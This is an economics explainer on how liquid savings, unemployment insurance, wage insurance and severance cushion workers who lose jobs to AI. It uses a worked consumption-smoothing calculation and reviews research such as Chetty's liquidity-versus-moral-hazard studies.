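# Household savings and the cost of losing a job to AI

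## Job loss, savings and the ways to cushion it

Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs that work done. Economists have long studied it in factory closures and recessions, and the spread of AI into office work has made the subject more urgent. The harm depends on how much pay the worker loses, for how long, and what the household has to live on in the meantime.

In an example that leaves out taxes and benefits for now, an insurer lays off two claims handlers, Ruth and Joe, on the same day. Each earned $1,000 a week and spent all of it. Ruth has $52,000 in savings, enough for a year, while Joe has $1,000, enough for a week. Both find new work after 20 weeks, so each has lost $20,000 in wages.

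Ruth goes on living much as before. She starts the new job with $32,000 left and can spread the loss over the rest of her life by spending slightly less each year. Joe has to get through nineteen weeks by cutting his spending or borrowing. He first gives up restaurant meals, which he barely misses, then the car payment, the dentist and eventually the rent. Each further $100 he cuts hurts more than the last, so the same $20,000 loss does more damage when he has to absorb it within a few months. He may also have to take a job at $600 a week if one turns up in week three, while Ruth could wait for something better.

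The money in their accounts is liquid wealth, which a household can spend within days. Studies differ on which other assets they count and which debts they subtract, so their figures are not always comparable. A household's buffer is the number of weeks or months of its usual spending that its liquid wealth would cover. Ruth's buffer is 52 weeks and Joe's is one. Joe's household is hand-to-mouth, meaning that it has almost no liquid wealth and so its spending follows its income. Hand-to-mouth households are not necessarily poor. Joe might own half of a $400,000 house and have a decent pension, and still be unable to buy groceries in his second week without income.

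Ruth is practising consumption smoothing, which means keeping spending steady when income changes by drawing on savings, borrowing, benefits or a partner's pay. In principle Joe could do the same by borrowing, since he will be earning again soon. But he faces a borrowing constraint, the limit on how much a household can borrow against income it expects to earn later. A bank can't know that he will have a job in 20 weeks, and an applicant without a payslip looks like a bad risk, so the constraint tends to tighten just when he needs the loan.

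### The gap and the pay cut

So far Ruth and Joe have each lost only the wages of those 20 weeks, or $20,000. Suppose their new jobs pay $800 a week, $200 less than their old ones. Perhaps the new employers don't value years of experience with the old insurer's claims, or perhaps software has taken over enough of the work everywhere that claims handlers earn less. If the lower pay lasts ten years (a number chosen only for illustration), each of them loses another $104,000, about five times what they lost while out of work.

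Savings can cover the gap between jobs well, but they are a poor way to make up for a pay cut. Ruth's remaining $32,000 would top up her wage to $1,000 a week for 160 weeks, or about three years, after which she would be in Joe's position. She would probably do better to spend less from the start. Easier credit would not help either of them much with the pay cut, because borrowing makes sense when people expect higher income later, and neither does.

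Much of the disagreement over remedies is about whether the gap or the pay cut does more harm. If the gap does most of the harm, the priority is to get cash quickly to people like Joe, and Ruth needs little help. If the pay cut does, Ruth needs help nearly as much as Joe. But a shortage of cash can also lead to a lower wage, as when a worker runs out of money in week three and takes the $600 job.

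### Who pays when a job ends

Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces part of the wage while an eligible worker is out of work. Each US state runs its own programme under federal rules. Employers fund it through payroll taxes, and three states also collect contributions from workers. An employer's state tax rate generally rises with the benefits its former workers have drawn. The replacement rate, the share of previous pay that a benefit replaces, is very roughly half for a middle earner. Every state caps the weekly payment, so the rate can be far lower for a well-paid programmer. Payments last up to 26 weeks in most states and as few as 12 in some. Triggers can add up to 13 or 20 weeks, and Congress has often added more in recessions. A trigger is a rule that automatically starts or extends payments when a statistic such as the unemployment rate passes a set level. At half pay, Joe would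 get $500 a week, or $10,000 over his 20 weeks, if he qualifies and claims, but many unemployed people receive nothing.

Unemployment insurance stops when a displaced worker takes a new job. If that job pays less than the old one, wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference. The United States has tried it on a small scale, for workers aged 50 or over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The federal government paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, provided the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. On those terms, Joe would receive $100 a week and reach the $10,000 limit after 100 weeks. The programme stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022.

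Severance is money an employer pays workers when it lays them off. No federal law requires it, so the amount depends on the contract, the company's policy or what a union has bargained for. A common formula is a week or two of pay for each year of service, given as a lump sum or as continued salary. In exchange, the worker usually promises not to sue. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a firm that doesn't give notice can owe workers their pay for those days. People with long service at prosperous companies tend to get more severance, and they are also more likely to have savings. In some states, severance also delays unemployment benefits.

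Cash transfers are government payments that do not depend on having lost a job. They can go to everyone or only to people below a certain income, and they can be made once or continue for life. In 2020 and 2021 the federal government borrowed to send most American adults three payments, of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. A universal basic income would be a regular, unconditional payment to every adult. Some people now look to AI itself to fund payments on that scale. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a survey of policy responses from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists taxes on companies' AI use and public wealth funds among the ideas being discussed.

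### AI and job loss in late 2026

Mass unemployment from AI has not appeared in the United States. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, against an expected gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two figures can diverge because the government counts jobs by surveying employers and unemployment by surveying households, and someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October. In the middle of that month, Brown and Rothschild's *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits, an indicator of layoffs, had stayed under 200,000 for a month, a run rarely seen since the 1960s.

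Employers mostly report the same picture. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) gives the results of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, held each August. In a year, AI use rose from 40% to 61% of service firms and from 26% to 51% of manufacturers. Among service firms using AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier. That is about one in forty of all service firms. No manufacturer had laid off workers because of AI. Just over a third of the service firms using AI had retrained staff instead.

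This evidence is limited because the survey covers one region and counts firms rather than workers, so a bank that cuts 5,000 people weighs the same as a dentist's office that cuts one. Adoption is also shallower than the headline suggests, since only 17% of workers used AI in the median service firm that had adopted it. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens once a firm reorganises around the technology.

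Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports from Challenger's figures that employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the month's total. AI-attributed cuts reached 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, up 160% on the same months of 2025, and have totaled 214,218 since 2023. Consumer-goods makers and insurers drove the November rise, whereas technology companies had driven increases earlier in the year. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41%, to 692,510 through November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

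US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026. Challenger's AI count averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough, since Challenger counts only announced cuts, and some of those happen slowly or never happen. Procter & Gamble, for example, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The AI count also varies widely from month to month, and was only 1,265 in October.

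A deeper problem is that nobody checks the reasons companies give for job cuts. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2022 has a motive to blame AI, because that sounds better to investors. Brookings notes that critics call this "AI washing". Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*, found that companies' AI-related reductions include jobs they cut to free up money for building and deploying AI, which is different from AI doing the work. Some firms also overestimated what AI could do. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, went back to recruiting human customer service staff, and Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short. A worker whom the firm rehires at the old wage loses income while out of work but avoids a pay cut on returning.

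Other errors run in the opposite direction. Gallup asked people who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main reason in their own words. Only 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, which covers the first quarter of 2026. That is close to the rough share from Challenger's count, which is mildly reassuring. But many of the others answered "restructuring" or "cost-cutting", or said that their role had gone, and James and Pendell point out that AI may be behind such decisions without anyone telling the worker.

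AI can also reduce hiring without displacing current workers. In the New York Fed survey, about 15% of AI-using service firms had hired fewer people because of AI, while 13% had hired more. Layoff counts don't include jobs that employers never advertise, but having fewer openings lengthens the search for people who have just lost a job. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, doesn't predict job loss either, because an exposed occupation might shrink or its workers might simply get more done.

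The cause of a job loss matters for the design of a remedy, even though it doesn't change the worker's rent. A state pays unemployment insurance whether the worker lost the job to a robot, a recession or a bad product. A programme reserved for people displaced by AI would need an official to decide whether AI was the cause, as the trade programme had to do for imports, and that official would often have to rely on a press release as evidence.

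Workers are more worried than the layoff figures would suggest. In Gallup's September polling, 27% feared that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Consumers in the New York Fed's monthly survey expected higher unemployment a year ahead more strongly in October than at any time since April 2020, the first full month of the pandemic shutdowns (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*). They also saw a somewhat greater, though still fairly low, risk of losing their own jobs. These surveys measure mood, which inflation was also worsening.

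Brown and Rothschild reported that in September Americans put their chance of finding another job within three months of a layoff at 46%, close to the lowest on record. It rose in October. Federal Reserve officials call this a low-hire, low-fire job market. Few people lose their jobs, but Americans expect roughly even odds of still looking for work three months after a layoff, and a one-week savings buffer would run out long before then.

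The small numbers of 2026 may not last. Brookings reports that chief executives of large companies privately expect significant AI-related layoffs within a few years. It also notes that the subject was barely on the federal agenda before 2026, and that the proposals which have since piled up address quite different problems. Most of the argument over displaced workers' incomes falls under five views:

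- The main harm is the stretch without a wage, which many households lack the cash to get through, so governments should repair and enlarge unemployment insurance.
- Lower pay in the next job costs displaced workers more than the time between jobs, and only wage insurance is aimed at it.
- AI will spread its losses so widely, and through so many channels, that no office can sort the deserving cases from the rest, and everyone should get cash.
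- Most workers in highly exposed occupations earn enough and have saved enough to carry themselves, so public money should go to the minority who can't.
- Money is a poor substitute for a job, and if AI removes jobs faster than people can find new ones, the thing to do is slow the automation down.

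## How much of the harm comes from having no savings: a calculation

Ruth had an easier time than Joe because she could get at money when she needed it and because she had $51,000 more. To isolate the effect of access to money, we can compare two households with the same income over the rest of their working lives, one that can move money between months and one that has to live on whatever comes in. We need a measure of harm that gives more weight to a dollar lost in a bad month than to one lost in a good month.

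### What a dollar is worth

Economists call the extra well-being from one more dollar of spending its marginal utility. They assume that it falls as a household spends more, which is why Joe cut restaurant meals before rent. The number γ (gamma) describes how fast it falls. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

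γ is also called risk aversion, because the faster extra dollars lose value for someone, the more income that person would give up to avoid a gamble. An even chance of living on $2,000 or $6,000 a month averages $4,000, but someone with a γ of 1 would accept as little as $3,464 a month for certain instead, and someone with a γ of 2 would accept as little as $3,000.

Nobody can observe γ directly, and different kinds of behaviour suggest different values. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), commissioned by the UK Treasury, collects British estimates. The way life satisfaction rises with income implies about 1.3, the progressivity of income tax about 1.5, and the amount of insurance people buy about 2.2. Freeman and Groom think 1 to 1.5 is the most likely range and recommend 1.25, but HM Treasury's official guidance, *Discounting* (2026), still uses 1. *Relative Risk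 Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) pools 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, finds a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. So for household spending, 1 is a reasonable low value and 2 is fairly high but not extreme.

### The measure

Write c₀ for the household's monthly spending before the job loss, cₜ for its spending in month t afterwards, and u(c) for the well-being it gets from spending c. Then:

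harm = sum over all months of (u(c₀) − u(cₜ)) / (u′(c₀) × c₀)

The numerator is the well-being lost in a month. In the denominator, u′(c₀) is the value of one more dollar in normal times, and c₀ is the number of dollars spent in a normal month. Dividing by the denominator converts the loss into months of normal consumption, with each dollar valued at what the last one was worth before the job loss. Dollars lost in a lean month are worth more than that, so the harm is larger than the money lost.

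With γ = 1, u is usually the natural logarithm, and the loss each month is ln(c₀/cₜ) months of normal consumption. With γ = 2, u(c) is −1/c, and the loss is c₀/cₜ − 1. The loss from a month on half the usual spending is therefore 0.69 months of normal consumption at γ = 1 and 1 month at γ = 2. The loss from a month on a quarter of the usual spending is 1.39 months at γ = 1 and 3 months at γ = 2.

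### One household, two spells

A household takes home $4,000 a month, spends all of it and has no savings. Its only earner loses the job with 240 working months left. In the short spell of unemployment, which lasts 6 months, the household lives on $1,600 a month in benefits. The worker then earns $3,400 a month for the remaining 234 months. In the long spell, which lasts 18 months, the same benefits stop after the first 6, close to the 26-week limit in most states. The household then lives for 12 months on $1,000 a month from odd jobs, relatives and food assistance, before the worker earns $3,400 a month for the remaining 222. There is no interest, and later months count as much as early ones.

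The 15% pay cut is an assumption, but pay cuts are common after a job loss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that among workers who in 2023–25 lost a job they had held for at least three years, and who were back in full-time work by January 2026, about half earned less than before.

This household is hand-to-mouth, but a second household with the same income can spread its spending evenly. If the spell is short, its income totals $805,200, or $3,355 a month. It would borrow $10,530 over the first six months and repay $45 a month afterwards. If the spell is long, its income totals $776,400, or $3,235 a month. It would then have to borrow $36,630, about nine months of its old spending, and few lenders would offer an unemployed person that much.

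For the short spell at γ = 1, the harm from each month on $1,600 is ln(4,000/1,600), or 0.916 months of normal consumption, which comes to 5.5 over six months. The harm from each month on $3,400 is only 0.1625, but over 234 months it comes to 38.0. The hand-to-mouth household therefore loses the equivalent of 43.5 months of normal consumption. The household that spends $3,355 throughout loses 0.1758 a month, or 42.2 in all. The difference of 1.3 months, about 3% of the 43.5, is the harm from being unable to smooth consumption.

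The result is very different for the long spell at γ = 2. Each of the six months on benefits adds 1.5 to the harm, or 9 in total. Each of the twelve months on $1,000 adds 3, or 36 in total, and the 222 months of lower pay add 39.2. The total harm is 84.2, compared with 56.8 for the household that spends evenly.

| Spell | γ | Harm when living on current income | Harm when spending evenly | Part due to being unable to smooth |
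|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 43.5 | 42.2 | 1.3 (3%) |
| Short | 2 | 50.3 | 46.1 | 4.2 (8%) |
| Long | 1 | 58.2 | 50.9 | 7.3 (12%) |
| Long | 2 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 27.4 (33%) |

At γ = 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend, the shares are 4% for the short spell and 17% for the long one. Thin savings matter little if the worker finds a job while benefits last, but a great deal if benefits run out first. At γ = 2, the twelve months on $1,000 make up 5% of the remaining working life but 43% of the harm.

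These percentages depend heavily on the pay cut, which adds 20 years of moderate harm to both columns. If the new job paid the full $4,000, being unable to smooth consumption would account for 34% of the harm from the short spell at γ = 1, and 59% at γ = 2. The harm from being unable to smooth would hardly change when measured in months of consumption, at 1.9 and 5.3 months. So two people who agree about how badly a cash shortage hurts can still disagree about whether it is the main problem if they expect different pay from the next job.

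How many people end up in the long spell also matters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 2.0 million Americans had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more in October 2026, or 27.6% of all the unemployed. Long spells are not extremely rare, but that share overstates the risk for someone who has just lost a job, because a person who is out of work for a year appears in about twelve monthly counts and a person who is out for a month appears in only one.

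A household can avoid most of the damage with less than $36,630. If it borrows $12,000, three months of its old spending, and uses it all over the year after benefits end, its spending doubles from $1,000 to $2,000 a month. At γ = 2, the loan removes about 70% of the harm from being unable to smooth spending, even after accounting for repayment.

The calculation assumes that the household that smooths its consumption knows on the first day how long the spell will last, but real households have to guess. Shimer and Werning, in *Liquidity and Insurance for the Unemployed*, distinguish between making sure that workers have enough cash to smooth their consumption and insuring them against not knowing how long they will be out of work. Even the household that can borrow freely is 9 to 11 months of consumption worse off in the long spell than in the short one. A loan can't make up that loss, because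 the household has to pay it back.

### What the calculation leaves out

**Rent and loan payments.** The calculation assumes that the household can cut all its spending in proportion, but a tenant can't pay only a quarter of the rent. Suppose $800 of the $4,000 goes on rent and loan payments that the household can't reduce. When its income drops to $1,000, its spending on everything else falls from $3,200 to $200. If γ applies only to spending other than these payments, the harm of the long spell at γ = 1 rises from 58 to 70 months, and the share due to being unable to smooth spending rises from 12% to 25%. At γ = 2, that share rises from 33% to 70%. The shares for the short spell also roughly double, to 5% at γ = 1 and 16% at γ = 2.

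This omission is probably the largest, and $800 is a modest figure for rent and debts together. These commitments do most of their harm early on, because within a year or two a household can move somewhere cheaper or sell the car. If they came to $1,000 or more, the household would have nothing left for food once its benefits ended. The formula would then give an infinite harm, which is unrealistic because in practice people stop paying their rent and debts.

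Defaulting on a payment is a way of borrowing. A tenant who skips $800 in rent has $800 for groceries, so default limits how far spending on essentials falls, and a calculation that leaves it out overstates the immediate harm. Default also causes later harm through late fees, a repossessed car or an eviction, and a damaged credit record that makes it harder to rent another flat. Which effect is larger depends on the creditor. A bank that agrees to wait three months has in effect made a cheap loan, but if a landlord evicts after one month, the tenant suffers a lasting loss even if the shortage of money was temporary.

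A partner's pay lowers the share of harm that comes from being unable to smooth spending. If a partner brings home $2,000 a month, the household normally spends $6,000 and has $3,000 in the worst months, which is half of its usual spending instead of a quarter. At γ = 2, that share falls from 33% to 14% in the long spell, and it would fall further if the partner could work more hours. An unemployed person also has time to cook and look for bargains, so living standards may fall by less than spending does.

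**Discounting and interest.** Most people and governments give less weight to the distant future. At the 3.5% a year that HM Treasury uses, a benefit 20 years away counts for about half as much as one today. Discounting therefore reduces the harm from the long pay cut more than the harm from the first lean months. If the household discounts at that rate and also pays 3.5% interest on its loan, the total for the long spell at γ = 2 falls from 84 to 71 months, but the share due to being unable to smooth spending rises from 33% to 37%. This adjustment is probably too large, since more than half of the 3.5% reflects the expectation that people will grow richer, and this household isn't growing richer. At credit-card interest rates, being able to borrow is worth much less than the table suggests, though having savings is not.

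**Taking a worse job for lack of cash.** In the calculation, both households get the same new job. Suppose instead that the hand-to-mouth worker in the short spell can't afford to wait for the job at $3,400 and takes one at $3,300 after three months. If the $100 difference lasts, the harm at γ = 1 rises from 43.5 to 48.3 months. That increase is more than three times the 1.3 months lost directly through uneven spending. But the worker might move to a better job later, and how often more cash leads to better pay is an open question.

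Unemployment can damage health in ways that a measure of spending misses. This adds to the harm for both households, though in the United States it probably adds more for those without savings. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) cites research in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Wealth protected the Americans but made no such difference in Europe. Europe's stronger safety nets may explain this, but attitudes to work differ too. More generous unemployment benefits in some US states reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk.

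The evidence on wealth is thinner than that contrast suggests. The review *Wealth and depression* found only four observational studies of depression after job loss. In one, Gallo and colleagues found that job loss was associated with more depressive symptoms four and six years later among people with below-median wealth, excluding their homes, but found no significant association among those above the median. In another, Berchick and colleagues found no significant relation with wealth.

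Using up savings may itself do harm. Among Americans aged 50 and over, *Extreme wealth loss and subsequent mental well-being among adults aged ≥50 years* links an extreme loss of wealth to odds of depressive symptoms about 1.3 times as high. Illness can cause both the loss and the symptoms, so losing the money doesn't explain all of the increase. But a 58-year-old worker who empties a retirement account to keep the household's spending steady may feel less protected than the formula implies.

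## The case that the unemployed mainly lack cash, and better unemployment insurance

In the long spell calculated above, the worst damage came in the year after benefits ran out. People who want to start by fixing unemployment insurance think the government can help most in months like these, because it can pay benefits now and collect contributions later.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody knows whom AI will displace. A decade ago, it notes, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training any more radiologists, who are now in greater demand than ever. A subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people, whereas unemployment insurance doesn't depend on predicting whose jobs AI will take.

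### How high benefits should be

More generous benefits relieve hardship, but they also lengthen unemployment, and somebody has to pay for the extra weeks. Martin Baily worked out in 1978 where the balance lies, and Raj Chetty showed in 2006 that the result holds in a much wider range of conditions. The Baily-Chetty rule is to raise benefits until the gain from smoother spending equals the cost of longer spells:

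(u′(c_u) − u′(c_e)) / u′(c_e) = ε / e

Here c_u is what a household spends when its worker is unemployed, c_e is what it spends when the worker is employed, and u′ is, as before, the value of one more dollar. The left side is the extra value of moving a dollar from months when people work and pay for the insurance to months when they are unemployed. On the right, ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which time out of work grows when benefits rise by 1%, and e is the share of time that workers are employed.

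Suppose Joe gets $500 a week in benefits for 20 weeks, and ε, the percentage increase in time out of work for each 1% increase in benefits, is 0.4. An extra $5 a week, or 1%, gives him $100 over the 20 weeks. It also lengthens his time out of work by 0.4%, about half a day, which costs the fund another $40. So each dollar of extra help costs the fund another 40 cents. If e, the share of workers who have jobs, is 0.95, that rises to 42 cents because people who are out of work don't pay in.

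Suppose that unemployed households spend 20% less than employed ones. At a γ of 2, a dollar is worth 56% more to the unemployed, since (1/0.8)² is 1.56. The gain of 56 cents exceeds the cost of 42 cents, so benefits should rise until the spending gap narrows to about 16%. At a γ of 1, the gain is only 25 cents, and benefits are already too high.

The simple rule also leaves out ordinary taxes. If Joe normally pays $200 a week in income and payroll tax, each extra week out of work costs the government $700 instead of $500, and the 40 cents rises to 56 cents. That would cancel the whole gain even at a γ of 2. Because such small changes can reverse the rule's result, using it requires better evidence about what cash is worth to people without work.

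### Two reasons for a longer search

In *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008), Chetty found a way to get that evidence without assuming a value for γ. He started by asking why people search for longer when benefits are higher.

One reason is moral hazard: the benefit lowers the reward for finding work, because it stops when the job starts. The other is the liquidity effect: cash frees the worker from having to take the first offer. To separate them, think of a dollar paid only to people out of work as two transactions. The government gives everyone a dollar whether they work or not, and then takes a dollar from those who find a job. In symbols:

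∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

Here s is how hard the worker searches, b is the benefit, A is cash the worker keeps whether or not they find a job, and w is the wage. Each term is the change in search effort from one more dollar of b, A or w. The term with A is the liquidity effect, and the term with w is moral hazard.

Someone with plenty of savings values a dollar about equally in or out of work, so an unconditional dollar hardly changes how hard they look for a job. Someone who can't pay the rent searches a little less hard after getting the dollar, because they need a wage less urgently. The response to unconditional cash therefore shows how much more a dollar is worth during unemployment. In the simplest version of the model, the liquidity effect divided by the moral hazard effect equals the left side of the Baily-Chetty rule.

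Chetty used differences in unemployment benefits between states and over time to study several thousand spells of unemployment among American men from the mid-1980s to 2000. Among households with little liquid wealth after subtracting debts, a 10% rise in benefits lengthened unemployment by roughly 7% to 10%. Among wealthier households, it had almost no effect. Moral hazard should lengthen unemployment in both groups, since anyone who takes a job loses the benefit, so the difference suggests that a shortage of cash explains the longer spells among poorer households.

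He then turned to severance, which can't cause moral hazard because workers keep it even if they find a job the next day. Workers who had received it still took longer to find jobs, and the difference was concentrated among those likely to have little savings. Combining the two comparisons, Chetty attributed 60% of the effect of benefits on search to liquidity and concluded that the best benefit level was more than half of the wage.

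A 60-40 split makes the left side of the rule 1.5, far above a cost of 0.42. A dollar would then be worth two and a half times as much to an unemployed worker as to an employed one. With a 20% fall in spending, that requires a γ of about 4, well above the 1 to 2 used in the earlier calculation. Fixed bills may explain much of the difference, since a household that can't cut its rent behaves as if extra dollars mattered more.

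The evidence isn't conclusive, because people with savings differ from people without them in patience, in the jobs open to them and in much else. The severance records also lacked data on wealth, so Chetty had to predict it from characteristics such as age, pay and education. In 2015 Camille Landais used kinks in US states' benefit formulas and found that liquidity and moral hazard mattered about equally, which still implies that a dollar is worth about twice as much to people when they are out of work as when they are employed.

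If this is right, a longer search is partly a gain. A worker who keeps looking for three more weeks because the rent is covered is doing what Ruth would do with her own money. A policy that shortened the search by making the worker poorer would improve the unemployment figures but remove that gain.

### Whether the next job is better

Austria provided a cleaner test of severance pay. Employers had to pay two months' salary to laid-off workers with at least three years of service, and nothing to those with less. David Card, Chetty and Andrea Weber, in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), used records of more than half a million job losses to compare workers just over and just under the three-year cutoff. The payment lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%. Extending unemployment benefits from 20 to 30 weeks lowered it by 5% to 9% during the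 first 20 weeks.

So cash alone slows the search, much as Chetty had argued. But the people who searched for longer didn't get economically significant wage gains, and their new jobs didn't last noticeably longer. This weakens the popular argument that benefits pay for themselves by getting people into better work. The extra time may still have spared some of them a long commute or a night shift, which wouldn't show up in the pay records.

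Later estimates conflict on whether longer benefits lead to better jobs. Arash Nekoei and Weber (2017), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, compared Austrians just under and just over 40, the age at which the maximum duration of benefits rose from 30 weeks to 39. The longer benefits raised wages in the next job by about 0.5%. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2016) found in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages* that each extra month out of work lowered the next wage by about 0.8%. Ammar Farooq, Adriana Kugler and Umberto Muratori (2020), in *Do Unemployment Insurance Benefits Improve Match Quality?*, found that benefits improved job matches in the United States after the 2008 recession, especially for women, non-white workers and the less educated.

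Nekoei and Weber offer a plausible explanation for the disagreement, which is that benefits let people aim for better jobs, but time out of work makes employers warier of them, and either effect can be larger. The Austrian gain would add only $17 a month to a wage of $3,400. The worker in the earlier calculation had lost $600 a month, so better benefits can't be expected to make up for the pay cut.

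### How much benefits prolong unemployment

The United States came close to an extreme test of generous unemployment insurance from April to July 2020, when the federal government added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates during the Pandemic* (2020) that this raised the median replacement rate to 145%. About three-quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than from their old job.

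In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues (2024) followed unemployed JPMorgan Chase customers through their bank records. They found that the supplement did little to discourage people from finding work but had a large effect on spending. An earlier analysis from the bank's research institute found that benefit recipients spent 10% more than before losing their jobs, while people still in work cut back by 10%. Unemployed people whose payments arrived late cut their spending by 20%.

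One of the 2024 findings fits poorly with the view that the unemployed mainly lack cash. Households that normally had little in the bank kept spending a large part of any extra money even when the supplements had built up their balances. Their low savings may reflect lasting habits as well as bad luck. If so, a one-off payment would not protect them for long, which favours weekly payments over a lump sum.

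Another test came in June 2021, when 22 states withdrew the federal pandemic benefits early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, used bank records to track people who had been receiving benefits that spring. By early August the withdrawal had taken 35% of them off benefits but raised their employment by only 4.4 percentage points. On average they lost $278 a week in benefits, gained $14 in earnings and cut their spending by $145. Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain used a monthly household survey and found a much stronger response. They estimated that the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into work rose by about two-thirds.

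The pandemic was an odd time to study job search, because many employers had shut and many workers expected their old jobs back. Studies from ordinary years find larger effects, though probably smaller than economists long believed. Jonathan Cohen and Ganong (2024), in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, reviewed the published estimates and concluded that statistically significant results were eight times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for this halved the average estimated effect.

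If the true ε is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the cost of an extra dollar for Joe falls from 42 cents to 21, or 28 including lost taxes. At a γ of 2, the gain is 56 cents, twice the 28-cent cost. At a γ of 1, the gain is 25 cents, so the gain and the cost roughly balance. Benefits do prolong unemployment, but the effect is not large enough to settle the case against raising them.

Benefits might also affect people who don't receive them. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues argued that the extensions to as much as 99 weeks after 2008 raised unemployment greatly, because employers had to offer higher wages and so created fewer jobs. In *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (2019), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis estimated the effect using errors in the early unemployment statistics, which had given some states longer extensions than they were due. They found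 that the extensions added no more than 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Their method is more convincing because states otherwise extend benefits when jobs are disappearing, which makes it hard to tell how much of the unemployment the extensions caused.

The Trump administration has chosen to target moral hazard. A rule it proposed in 2026 would require claimants to do more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. Stricter rules may get some people back to work sooner, but they don't help a worker who is searching hard and has run out of money.

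### What workers would pay for cover

Private companies don't sell unemployment insurance because many people see a layoff coming, and they would be the keenest buyers. Nathaniel Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that American workers would pay up to about 60% more than they could expect to get back. But an insurer would have to charge more than 300% above the average worker's expected payout to cover its costs. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem because people with safe jobs pay in too.

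In Sweden, everyone who qualifies gets a flat basic unemployment benefit, and workers can pay for extra cover linked to their wage. In *The Value of Unemployment Insurance*, Landais and Johannes Spinnewijn (2021) found evidence that this extra cover was worth more than the fall in spending after a job loss, only about 13%, suggests. Unemployed people spent about 25% more of each additional krona than employed people did, a sign that cash was much scarcer for them. Workers' purchases of cover also implied a higher value, though it varied widely from person to person.

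### Who falls through

American unemployment insurance pays much less, and to far fewer people, than this research would justify. In 2023 and 2024, regular state benefits reached 25% to 30% of the unemployed. Some of the others had quit, used up their benefits or not worked long enough, so the share is considerably higher among people who were laid off. In a 2022 survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only about a quarter of unemployed people who had worked in the past year had applied for benefits, and more than half of the rest thought they weren't eligible.

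Independent contractors get nothing from regular unemployment insurance because no employer pays contributions for them. Graduates looking for a first job get nothing either, because they have no wage record. Both gaps matter if companies respond to AI by dropping freelancers and hiring fewer beginners. Congress created a programme to cover the self-employed during the pandemic but let it end after a year and a half.

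About a dozen states pay unemployment benefits for fewer than 26 weeks, and Florida and North Carolina stop at 12 when unemployment is low. The maximum weekly benefit varies even more. In late 2025 it was $235 in Mississippi, $275 in Florida, $450 in California and $1,152 in Washington state.

A programmer on $150,000 earns about $2,885 a week. The maximum unemployment benefit replaces 40% of that in Washington, 16% in California and under 10% in Florida. In California it comes to roughly $1,950 a month, less than many mortgage payments. One argument for the caps is that higher earners are more likely to have savings and severance, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. But the caps apply regardless of savings, so a programmer with a year's spending in the bank gets the same benefit as one who spent all their savings on a house last spring.

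Losing a job often means losing health insurance too. Edwards (2026), a labour economist, calls this the main obstacle to long-term support for the unemployed, because workers who stay on the employer's plan must also pay the employer's share. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. That is $2,250 a month, more than the $1,600 benefit in the earlier calculation. A subsidised private plan or Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, may be cheaper for those who qualify.

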